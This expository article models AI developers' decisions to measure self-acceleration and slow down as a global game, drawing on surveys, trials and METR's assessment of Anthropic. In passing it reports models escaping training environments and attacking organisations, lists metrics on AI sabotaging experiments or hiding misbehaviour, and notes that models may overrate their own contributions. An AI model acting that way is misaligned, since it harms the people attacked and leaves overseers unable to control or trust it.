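# Why AI developers might measure, or avoid measuring, how much AI speeds up their own research

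## The decision to slow down, modelled as a global game

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and search for better training methods for the next generation of models. *Self-acceleration* means AI systems speeding up this research and development. *More than 1,200 AI workers ... are asking for Washington's help building an AI slowdown plan* (Nolan, 2026) uses a more familiar term, recursive self-improvement, which it explains as AI systems doing much of the design and training of their successors. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster research goes, because a company can have a model do nearly all its programming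 and still wait for computing power, or for people to decide which experiment to run next.

Measuring how strong self-acceleration is takes staff time and computing power, and the result may be unwelcome. Strong self-acceleration is a reason for *slowing*, which means deliberately improving models' capabilities at a lower pace, but a developer that slows while its rivals carry on may lose its position to them. How much a developer wants to know therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists study decisions of this kind as *global games*, in which players try to coordinate while each has slightly different evidence about the facts.

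### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stressed that the signers were asking for mechanisms to use later. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

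SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers at launch, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Signers made up only about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which is rough because its staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

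The signers also explained why no company was already slowing down by itself. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Two chief executives had said much the same six months earlier, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this exchange as the starting point for a model of two firms. Answering committed neither man to anything, so the exchange is weak evidence of what either would do. But it does describe a definite preference, which is to slow down if the others do and otherwise continue.

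### Coordination games and global games

In economics, a game is a situation in which each party's outcome depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own. In a *coordination game*, each player does best by doing what the others do, so "everyone acts" and "nobody acts" can both be equilibria, even if every player prefers the first. Actions in such a game are *strategic complements*, meaning that a player gains more from an action when others take it too. If a player gains less from an action when others take it, the actions are *strategic substitutes*.

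Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, give an example of complements. A government has fixed its exchange rate, and each of many speculators can bet against the currency at some cost. If the economy is weak enough, the government gives up the fixed rate even without an attack. If the economy is strong enough, the currency would fall so little that even a successful attack would not repay its cost. In the range between, an attack succeeds only if enough speculators join it. When every speculator knows the exact state of the economy, both outcomes are equilibria in that range, and the model does not determine which one occurs. Morris and Shin proved that when each speculator instead observes the state with a small error of its own, there is a single critical state, and the government gives up the fixed rate only if the economy is weaker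 than that.

It matters a lot that each speculator's error is its own. A *private signal* is evidence that only one player has, such as a developer's internal records of how quickly it finishes projects. A *public signal* is evidence that all players have and know the others have. Players learn about their rivals' beliefs as well as about the world from a public signal, which makes it easier for everyone to move together to one outcome or the other. With private signals, no player can be sure what the others have seen.

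*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced global games, in which chance draws the payoffs from a class of possible games and each player observes them with some noise. In their standard example, which Morris and Shin (2000) retell in *Global Games*, two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while staying out pays nothing. If both players know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which they play the same action: both invest or neither does. If each sees θ with a little private noise, each invests exactly when its own signal exceeds ½. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in two-player, two-action games, vanishing noise always selects the "risk-dominant" outcome. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the outcome a player would choose if it thought the other was equally likely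 to take either action.

### The baseline model

This section applies the theory to AI developers, which has no published precedent, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Researchers have modelled AI races in other ways. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study two countries that have the same information about risks and rewards, and they list private information as a subject for future work. The most similar model is in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, where two AI labs, each with its own private warning system, decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to disclose what they have seen. Its main results concern labs that wait too long to act and warnings that rivals distrust.

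Suppose many developers, each too small to settle the outcome alone, decide once and simultaneously whether to slow down or continue. Continuing returns 0. Slowing returns 1 − c if a joint slowdown takes hold and −c if it does not, where c is between 0 and 1. The 1 stands for a developer's benefit from a successful slowdown, mainly time to test and secure its models without falling behind. The revenue and position it gives up by slowing are represented by c, as a fraction of that benefit.

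The state, θ, is the true strength of self-acceleration, which no developer observes exactly. A slowdown takes hold if the share of developers slowing is at least 1 − θ, so it needs 70 percent of developers when θ = 0.3 but only 20 percent when θ = 0.8.

The model's result depends mostly on this assumption. The stronger self-acceleration is, the more people outside the industry want a slowdown. Legislators threaten rules, large customers and insurers ask for assurances, and governments become willing to put pressure on holdouts. With this support, fewer developers have to join for the slowdown to hold. Something like this happened in 2026. A week after the statement appeared, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it and called for mandatory rules, pointing to models that had escaped their training environments and attacked real organisations (Gottheimer, 2026, in *STATEMENT*). In September the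 lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to agree on a common framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Still, Gottheimer was reacting to security incidents, which are much easier to see from outside than the speed of a company's research. If outsiders cannot tell how strong self-acceleration is, their support will follow θ only loosely.

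θ is an index, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that research is going 50 percent faster. Its scale is set so that 0 and 1 mark the points beyond which a developer's better choice no longer depends on what the others do. Below 0, the required share exceeds 100 percent. Self-acceleration is so weak, and outside support so thin, that a slowdown would fail even if every developer joined, so continuing is the better choice. Above 1, the required share is negative. Outside pressure alone is enough to make the slowdown hold, so slowing is the better choice.

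For values of θ in between, suppose that every developer knows θ and knows that the others know it. If θ = 0.4, for example, 60 percent must slow. A developer that slows gains 1 − c if all the others slow too, and loses c if none of them do. Each developer therefore does best to do what it expects all the others to do, so there are two equilibria, one in which all developers slow and one in which none do. All of them prefer the first, but none can bring it about alone.

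### Why private evidence leaves one equilibrium

Each developer now receives a private signal x, equal to θ plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The prior is "diffuse", meaning that before seeing its signal a developer regards every value of θ as equally likely. After seeing x, it believes that θ follows a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation σ. Φ(z) denotes the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

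Suppose each developer slows if its signal is above some cutoff k and continues otherwise. When the true state is θ, the share of developers with signals above k is Φ((θ − k)/σ). This share rises with θ, while the share that a slowdown needs, 1 − θ, falls. The two are equal at exactly one state. That state is the *slowing threshold* θ*, above which a joint slowdown takes hold:

Φ((θ* − k)/σ) = 1 − θ*

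The cutoff itself has to make sense for the developer whose signal is exactly k. If that developer strictly preferred to slow, then a developer with a slightly lower signal would also want to slow, and k would be too high. So it must be indifferent, which means that the chance of the slowdown taking hold must equal the cost of slowing. From where it stands, that chance is the probability that θ exceeds θ*:

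Φ((k − θ*)/σ) = c

Because the bell curve is symmetric, Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z). Apply this to the first equation and it becomes Φ((k − θ*)/σ) = θ*. The left-hand side is now the same as in the second equation, and therefore

θ* = c

The cutoff is therefore k = c + σΦ⁻¹(c), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Morris and Shin had already used the same payoffs to model lenders deciding whether to renew a loan to a project that fails if too many of them pull out. Their model has the value of the collateral in place of c, and they find the same answer when the noise is small.

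The result follows from a developer's uncertainty about where it ranks among its rivals. If its signal is exactly at the cutoff and the prior is diffuse, the share of rivals with higher signals is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Rivals with higher signals slow down, so the chance that at least 1 − θ* of them slow is θ*. Slowing is worthwhile when that chance is at least c.

So far this shows that only one cutoff can be an equilibrium. Other patterns of behaviour can be ruled out by starting from two extreme assumptions about rivals. Take c = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, and suppose first that a developer makes the most optimistic assumption, that every rival slows whatever its signal. The slowdown would then take hold at any θ from 0 upwards. A developer wants at least even odds of that happening, so it would not slow on a signal below 0. All the developers can work this out, so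 none expects a rival with a signal below 0 to slow. But then the slowdown fails at every θ below about 0.12, so nobody should slow on a signal below 0.12 either. Repeating the step raises this lower bound to 0.20, then 0.26, then 0.31. The most pessimistic assumption, that no rival ever slows, leads by the same reasoning to an upper bound, above which every developer slows. It falls from 1 to 0.88, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.69. Both bounds converge on 0.5, so the only remaining strategy is to slow on signals above 0.5 and not on signals below it.

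With c = 0.5 the threshold and the cutoff are both 0.5. For σ = 0.1 the outcome at different states looks like this:

| True state θ | Share that must slow | Share that does slow | Does the slowdown take hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.1% | No |
| 0.4 | 60% | 16% | No |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Just |
| 0.6 | 40% | 84% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20% | 99.9% | Yes |

The troubling row is θ = 0.4, where each developer would gain 0.5 if all of them slowed down. Instead, 84 percent continue and gain nothing, while the 16 percent whose signals happened to be high slow down and lose 0.5 each. The same failure occurs at every state between 0 and θ*, even though a joint slowdown would benefit all the developers. A higher c widens this range. If c is 0.8, the slowdown succeeds only once θ reaches 0.8, and a developer joins only if its signal is at least about 0.88.

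The formula for θ* does not depend on the size of the errors because the prior is diffuse. If developers share an earlier belief or public evidence, the quality of their evidence affects the threshold, and there can again be two equilibria if the public evidence is good enough relative to the private evidence.

### Few developers, unequal developers, and the type of game

There are only a few frontier developers, so each one's decision affects whether a slowdown succeeds. Suppose there are five of equal size, with c = 0.5 and very little noise. At θ = 0.4, a slowdown needs three of the five. A developer at the cutoff considers it equally likely that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 rivals will slow. It needs at least two of them to join it, so its chance of success is 3 in 5, which is above c. Just below θ = 0.4, it needs three rivals, and its chance drops to 2 in 5, which is below c. The threshold is therefore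 0.4, instead of 0.5 as with very many developers, because a developer that slows is itself a fifth of the industry. Chance also has a larger effect on the outcome. With very many developers, the errors in their signals average out and θ alone determines the outcome, but five signals may all come out low by accident. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome survives for any number of players and actions as the noise vanishes, so long as actions are complements. Which outcome survives may depend on the details of the noise.

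Inequality between developers is harder to deal with. The baseline gives every developer the same c, although a leader and a laggard have different things to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, distinguishes a frontrunner that can pause from a position of strength from a laggard tempted to cut corners to catch up. The number of labs can also matter in a way the baseline leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the danger as common to all labs, so each lab counts only its own fraction of it. Adding labs then strengthens each one's incentive to go faster.

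Writers also disagree about whether slowing down is a game of complements. Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so evidence about the other's intentions makes no difference, even though both would prefer joint restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this holds only when the probability of catastrophe is low. Racing against a rival that has paused brings either victory or disaster, so if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a probability of disaster above 10 percent makes the race a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues find a similar threshold. If accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent, and first place is worth 100 and second place 20, the expected gain from accelerating is 20. Joint restraint is then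 an equilibrium if the shared loss from catastrophe is above 20, and otherwise the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Other models identify the range of risk in which both outcomes are possible. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), when players can only be always safe or always unsafe, both are equilibria if the maximum risk of disaster is between about 0.52 and 0.92. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously and also find three regions: only racing at low risk, racing or pacing at intermediate risk, and only pacing at high risk. These results depend on the payoffs the modellers chose, so they cannot establish which region the industry is in. In both models, though, the size of the danger determines which outcomes are possible, and a coordination game is a reasonable description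 over a wide middle range.

The baseline can accommodate part of the objection. It assumes that a developer that continues gets 0 even when the others' slowdown succeeds. Suppose instead that it gains h, for instance by picking up customers. Before subtracting c, slowing is then worth only 1 − h more than continuing when the slowdown succeeds, and the same derivation gives θ* = c/(1 − h). With c = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. Once h reaches 1 − c, continuing is at least as good whatever the others do, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If h exceeds 1, slowing is a strategic substitute. Hassabis's answer in January, taken at face value, implies that h is below 1 − c for his company, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would not pause just because everybody else did, but his answer deserves little weight. The baseline applies to developers that would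 gain less by holding out than by joining, and some developers may gain at least as much by holding out.

The model also treats a long contest as one simultaneous choice, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing forever can be an equilibrium when developers learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped. Under suitable conditions, sufficiently fast news rules that equilibrium out. In their later paper, pacing is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its internal capabilities, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

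Developers may not be able to solve these problems by telling each other what they have seen. In Morris and Shin's analysis of the two-player investment game, a player that gains from the other's investment whatever it does itself has a reason to exaggerate, and there is no equilibrium in which both players report their signals truthfully and reach the best joint outcome. AI developers are in much the same position, since each is better off when its rivals slow down. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, evidence of danger also fails to bring about joint action if rivals suspect that it overstates the risk. Warnings in that model are most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify them.

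## What counts as evidence of self-acceleration, and what it costs to get

In the baseline model, every developer receives a signal of θ at no cost. A real developer has to build one from surveys, activity logs, experiments and test scores, and most of these measure something other than self-acceleration.

People often confuse four quantities when they discuss self-acceleration. *Felt speed* is how much faster people believe AI makes them. *Task speed* is how much faster they finish a given piece of work with AI than without it, measured by the clock. *AI's share* is the fraction of the research that AI systems do instead of people. The *acceleration factor* is the rate at which a developer's models improve, divided either by the rate in an earlier period or by the rate the developer would manage today without AI.

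The state θ corresponds to an acceleration factor measured against research without AI. No developer runs a second copy of itself without AI, so it has to estimate how fast that research would go. Its own pace in an earlier period is much easier to observe, but it has probably hired people and bought chips since then, and would have sped up somewhat anyway. AI's share of the work is an even weaker measure of pace. If AI starts doing a third of the work and the company cuts its research staff by a third, its models may improve no faster than before.

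### Why a large speedup can have a small effect

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to each other. AI makes the coding 12 times faster and leaves everything else alone. Work that used to take a week now takes half a week plus a twenty-fourth, so the researchers are only 1.85 times as fast. In general, if a share s of the time goes a times faster, then

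overall speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/a)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. It applies again to the company as a whole, because a developer also waits for training runs to finish and for computing power to become free. If researchers' work takes half the time between one model and the next, and this waiting takes the other half, s is again one half. Setting a to 1.85 then gives an acceleration factor of 1.30 relative to research without AI.

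| Speedup in coding | Speedup in researchers' work | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| 12 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The halves are illustrations, and the result depends heavily on them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a higher estimate, a guess that AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast if every employee at Anthropic worked four times as fast. The formula gives the same answer if about 57 percent of the time between models depends on people's work. The author thought a fourfold speedup very unlikely when he wrote, and put the real one at about 1.55, with low confidence.

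A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes a fixed mix of work. In practice, people do more of whatever AI makes faster, and AI gradually takes on the tasks that used to limit the pace of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, used this to argue for a larger effect. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even unlimited coding speed could only have doubled the amount of code. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, under every standard economic model he tried.

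He assumes, however, that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. One of Kwa's readers on the forum LessWrong suggested that when code is easier to produce, a team may test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. The amount of code could then rise eightfold with little effect on anything the company cares about.

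### Surveys and trials

The easiest way to estimate the speedup is to ask people. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *value* they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected a gap because people are tempted to do work that AI has made easy, even if it isn't important. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though her project hardly needs one.

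Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. About 70 percent of participants received payments, which averaged $200 and totaled roughly $50,000.

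A developer can survey its own staff for even less, but a badly designed survey may not be worth the cost. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Two of Anthropic's model reports around that time relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people. A later one used a Slack poll of 130 people.

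METR's staff had in mind a randomised trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The slowdown is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than the agents developers use today. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still relevant, since METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

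In February, METR (2026) reported data from a second trial, which began in August 2025. This time AI seemed to save time. Developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18 percent faster with it, and new recruits about 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR put little trust in these figures because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed much of the work on which AI helped most.

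A company can order its staff to take part in a trial, but it loses research while they work without AI. Suppose AI doubles researchers' output, and 50 of them work without it for half of one month. The company loses the equivalent of 12.5 researcher-months of normal, AI-assisted work. If AI quadruples their output, it loses almost 19. The loss is therefore greatest when AI helps most, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to want the result. The trial measures task speed, and the company still has to work out the acceleration factor from that.

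### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

Companies also have plenty of data that they collect anyway. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time for one AI agent) for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The figure shows how quickly use has grown, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person also reached a record in August, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown a lot too.

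OpenAI considers success at real tasks a more useful measure, but harder to develop. It had an AI agent review researchers' sessions with other agents and judge whether those agents had done what the researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the rates exclude tasks whose outcome the reviewing agent couldn't determine. Research has many such tasks, such as deciding whether an idea is worth another month of work.

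In November OpenAI published a second set of figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), dividing its measures into inputs (such as spending on agents), process (such as researchers' views on AI) and outputs. The outputs include lines of code, experiments and the company's own index of model capabilities. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This unevenness makes the bottleneck calculation relevant. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and says that overall progress will probably not keep up with its activity figures.

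Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three measures: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is cheap, but they may overrate their contribution. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest as before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

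*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper by outside researchers Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes a longer list of 14 metrics and discusses how feasible and commercially sensitive they are. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. Of those relevant to self-acceleration, the paper rates benchmarks of research skills as highly feasible, and trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams as only moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive. Another metric, the share of research spending that goes on computing power instead of staff, would be easy to calculate, but it also rises when chips become more expensive.

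Of the proposed metrics, compute efficiency comes closest to an acceleration factor. It measures how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same test score. If a score takes half as much computing power as it did a year ago, efficiency has doubled. A large, sustained rise in this rate would suggest better training methods, but either AI or people could have produced them. Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because of ambiguities like this. They also observe that if AI-only teams outperformed people, publishing the result could alarm the public about unemployment or an uncontrollable "intelligence explosion". A developer might therefore prefer not to run that comparison, even if it cost little.

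### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to estimate an acceleration factor is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators worked inside the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

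METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks into one score. It accounts for how difficult each benchmark is, so two models can have comparable scores even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version adds many internal benchmarks, and its scores do not match Epoch's public ones.

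METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

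The confidence interval covers chance variation in the scores but not uncertainty about the method. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

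Self-acceleration is hard to measure partly because a company releases few models, and each one can move the trend. For an earlier calculation, Anthropic fitted a line through just eight of its models. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later but less capable, scored only about one point above it. An analyst who looked only at Mythos Preview would have drawn a very different conclusion from one who looked only at Opus 4.7.

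Even a perfect measurement of the trend would not show what caused it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. A developer that saw its rate of progress almost double at that time and attributed the change to AI doing the research would probably have been wrong. The acceleration also means that progress was already fast during METR's reference period.

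METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, then AI accounts for a factor of about 1.7. Researchers already had some help from AI in the reference period, so the factor compared with no AI would be higher. The 80 percent was not calculated from data. METR (2026) had explained in July that such a calculation is hard because it requires estimating everything else that contributed to faster progress. Individual successes, such as an AI system finding a better algorithm, do not show how much AI contributes either, because companies report the successes and not the failures.

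The tasks that the index covers also matter. Much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers, and Lorica doubts that it carries over straightforwardly to more complicated work. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three, so the choice of measure matters even among benchmarks.

### How much precision a developer can buy

*Precision* is one divided by the variance of a signal's error, so better evidence has higher precision. One way to express METR's results in the model is to let θ rise linearly from 0 to 1 as the acceleration factor rises from 1 to 3. This scale is arbitrary, since the right one depends on how strongly governments and customers would react to each level of self-acceleration, but it gives a rough idea of the sizes involved.

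On this scale, METR's estimate of 1.9 becomes 0.45, and its confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.9. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 and a precision of 36. The wider range, from 1.3 to 3 on the original scale, is a better guide to what METR believes, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats it as a confidence interval. If it is a 95 percent interval, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the precision is only 21. The earlier example assumed a precision of 100, since each developer's error had a standard deviation of 0.1.

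METR's assessment took about 28 staff-weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Suppose that half of the variance in METR's error would shrink in proportion to further work, through more interviews, cleaner data and better tests, and that the other half would remain whatever anyone did. The variance after m times as much work is then 0.0235/m + 0.0235, which gives these values:

| Staff-weeks | Standard deviation of the error | Precision |
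|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.22 | 21 |
| 56 | 0.19 | 28 |
| 112 | 0.17 | 34 |
| 280 | 0.16 | 39 |
| Unlimited | 0.15 | 43 |

The even split is a guess, but any error that does not shrink limits how high precision can go. Here the second 28 staff-weeks raise precision by 7, while the 168 staff-weeks between the third and fourth rows raise it by only about 5.

Staff time is probably the smallest burden of collecting this evidence. If half a person-year costs $250,000, a researcher in OpenAI's top tenth of agent users, who spends more than $7,000 a day on AI, spends as much in about 36 days. Trials that take AI away from researchers are a bigger burden, for the reasons above. The biggest may be the risk of revealing secrets, because evidence about why models are improving faster is also evidence about how to improve them. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the redactions. A developer that measures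 in secret avoids this problem but can't use the results to convince anyone else.

The developer could reduce some of the remaining error by waiting. If models arrive at regular intervals and progress is steady, observing for twice as long cuts the error in the estimated rate of progress by nearly two-thirds. Adding staff would not make those later models arrive sooner. But self-acceleration may change during the wait, and the developer has to decide without the later data whether to slow down.

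None of the methods described here could reliably tell a 1.97-fold acceleration from a doubling, which is where Anthropic's safety policy sets a trigger for the rate of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that it had not reached a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company had already reached the trigger.

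The errors that more work does not remove are also likely to be similar across companies. If a popular benchmark overstates progress on real research, it does so for every developer that uses it, and developers that all rely on METR will share METR's mistakes. In the baseline model, developers' errors were independent, so high and low signals balanced out across the industry. Shared errors could instead lead all the developers to slow down too early, or all of them too late.

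## How the quality of evidence moves the slowing threshold

The baseline result, θ* = c, assumes that developers have no opinion about self-acceleration until they look at their own data. In practice, developers read the same METR reports and run the same benchmarks, so they already share many opinions about it. When they share a belief, better private evidence can either raise or lower the slowing threshold.

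### Adding a shared belief

Suppose every developer starts with the same belief, that θ is normally distributed with mean μ and precision α, and all of them know this. Each then receives a private signal x with precision β, which it did not choose or pay for. Its best estimate of θ is a weighted average of the shared mean and its own signal, (αμ + βx)/(α + β), with precision α + β.

The threshold comes from the same two conditions as before. At θ*, the share of developers with signals above the cutoff k must be exactly the share that a slowdown needs:

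Φ(√β·(k − θ*)) = θ*

A developer whose signal is k must also be indifferent. If m stands for its best estimate, (αμ + βk)/(α + β), this means

Φ(√(α + β)·(m − θ*)) = c

The first condition gives k = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β. Putting this into the second and rearranging gives

Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(1 + α/β)·Φ⁻¹(c) + (α/√β)·(θ* − μ)

Economists already know this equation in another form. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) uses the same payoffs for people deciding whether to attack a currency or a government, and 1 − θ corresponds to the strength of the target.

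The left-hand side is the threshold on a stretched scale. It is zero when θ* is ½ and grows without limit as θ* approaches 1. The first term on the right is the effect of the cost. If c is above ½, a developer needs to be fairly confident of success before it slows. When the shared belief is strong, the developer gives less weight to its own signal, so the signal has to be more extreme to make the developer confident. The factor √(1 + α/β) measures how much more extreme.

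The second term is the effect of expectations. The threshold rises if developers expect θ to be below it, because θ* − μ is then positive, and falls if they expect θ to be above it. The weight α/√β is large when the shared belief is firm and private evidence is poor. With no shared belief, α is 0, so the second term disappears and θ* = c again.

### Complacent and alarmed developers

If α = 1 and c = 0.5, the first term is zero. Complacent developers expect little self-acceleration (μ = 0), and alarmed ones expect a lot (μ = 1).

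| Precision of private signals (β) | θ* if complacent | Cutoff k if complacent | θ* if alarmed | Cutoff k if alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.57 | 0.22 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Better private evidence lowers the threshold for slowing among complacent developers and raises it among alarmed ones. When β = 1, a complacent developer at the cutoff has a signal of 1.57, but the shared belief pulls its estimate down to 0.78. It therefore suspects that its signal is too high, and puts the chance that any given rival has seen a higher one at only 26 percent. Because it expects few rivals to slow with it, it wants very strong evidence before slowing. When β = 16, the chance that a given rival has seen a higher signal is 46 percent, close to the 50 percent of the baseline model. An alarmed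 developer, by contrast, expects most rivals to slow even if its own evidence is weak, and better private evidence makes it less sure that they will.

The two cases divide at m, the best estimate held by the developer at the cutoff. Differentiating the formula shows that better private evidence lowers the threshold if μ is below m and raises it if μ is above m. With c = 0.5, m equals θ*. If a developer loses a lot by slowing, m is higher, so developers who expect quite a lot of self-acceleration still count as complacent. For example, with c = 0.8 and μ = 0.8, raising β from 1 to 16 lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.81.

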